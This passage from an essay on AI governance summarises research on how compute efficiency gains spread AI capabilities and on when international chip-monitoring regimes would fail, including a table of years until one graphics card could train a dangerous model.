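Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, accept that this happens but argue that efficiency also helps the largest owners of compute. In their model, an investment of i dollars buys b operations, which produce a model with performance p:

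b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h represents the price of hardware and f_a the quality of the algorithms. As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same budget also produces a better model, which they call the performance effect.

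Suppose a large company spends $1 billion on a training run and a small one spends $10 million. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as many operations, each dollar buys 4.5 times as much effective compute every year. After about three years, the small company can match the large one's original model for $10 million. But the large company's $1 billion also buys about 100 times as much as before, so it is still 100 times ahead. If it has raised its spending 3.5-fold a year, as leading developers have, it is more than 4,000 times ahead.

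The companies that own the most compute should therefore usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments can address the most severe risks by watching these companies, "at least for a time". The companies and governments could use that time to prepare defences, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

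This is a good reply to the claim that efficiency gains make chips unimportant, but it doesn't show that chip controls can stop a capability from spreading. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is still dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere, and Pilz and colleagues warn that attackers may have the advantage in biology. Some dangerous systems may also need little compute. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, thousands of times less than GPT-3. A lead also doesn't matter much once the best models can do everything useful in a field, because further efficiency gains then only help others catch up.

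The basic model also assumes that developers can use only the models they train themselves. But companies publish the parameters of some models, and spies may steal others. Distillation weakens the assumption further, although a company that relies on it also depends on the leading company's progress. Lifland and colleagues cite this dependence in response to the worry that slowing American companies would let China win. They argue that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal.

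### When control through compute would fail

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, asks how long governments will still be able to stop dangerous AI development if they decide to. He considers a strict international regime, based on a proposal by Scher and colleagues, that would ban training runs above a threshold, move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips.

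Such a regime fails if somebody can train a catastrophically dangerous model on a cluster too small to monitor. Barnett's clearest example is a model that needs only one consumer graphics chip. A card like the one in Byrnes's gaming PC could perform about 10^21 FLOP in a year at 35% utilisation. If the first dangerous model took 10^27 FLOP, efficiency would have to improve a millionfold:

| Efficiency gain per year | Years until one card is enough |
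|---|---|
| 1.6× (NanoGPT speedrun) | 29 |
| 3× (low end of Barnett's range) | 13 |
| 60× (high end of Barnett's range) | 3.4 |

The calculation doesn't account for improvements in graphics cards, or for one card having too little memory to train a large model in the usual way. The slower rates may also be more realistic for such a large reduction in compute. If many innovations help large runs more than small ones, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the gains will shrink as developers try to reproduce a model with less and less compute. But control would become difficult long before the requirement fell to a single card, because inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. Methods for spreading one training run across many sites would make control difficult even sooner.

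The regime could also fail suddenly. A model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so once a dangerous one exists, monitoring large clusters is no longer enough. The parameters of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, and there is no reliable way to prove that a company has deleted every copy. Barnett considers the release of a dangerous model and progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse, but he thinks governments could still undo some failures of chip monitoring.

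He sees no clear sign by which governments could know they were about to lose control, so he recommends that they act early by tracking existing chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated and developing reliable ways to monitor what chips are doing. These steps would cost fairly little and keep open the option of stopping AI development, though they would not stop it themselves.

Keeping a strict regime in place for more than a few months would probably also require limits on research into better algorithms. Barnett suggests that governments could keep track of leading researchers and regularly interview them about their work. But ideas are hard to control, which is one of the main reasons Sastry and colleagues gave for focusing on compute. Controlling them would be even harder if AI systems could do the research themselves.
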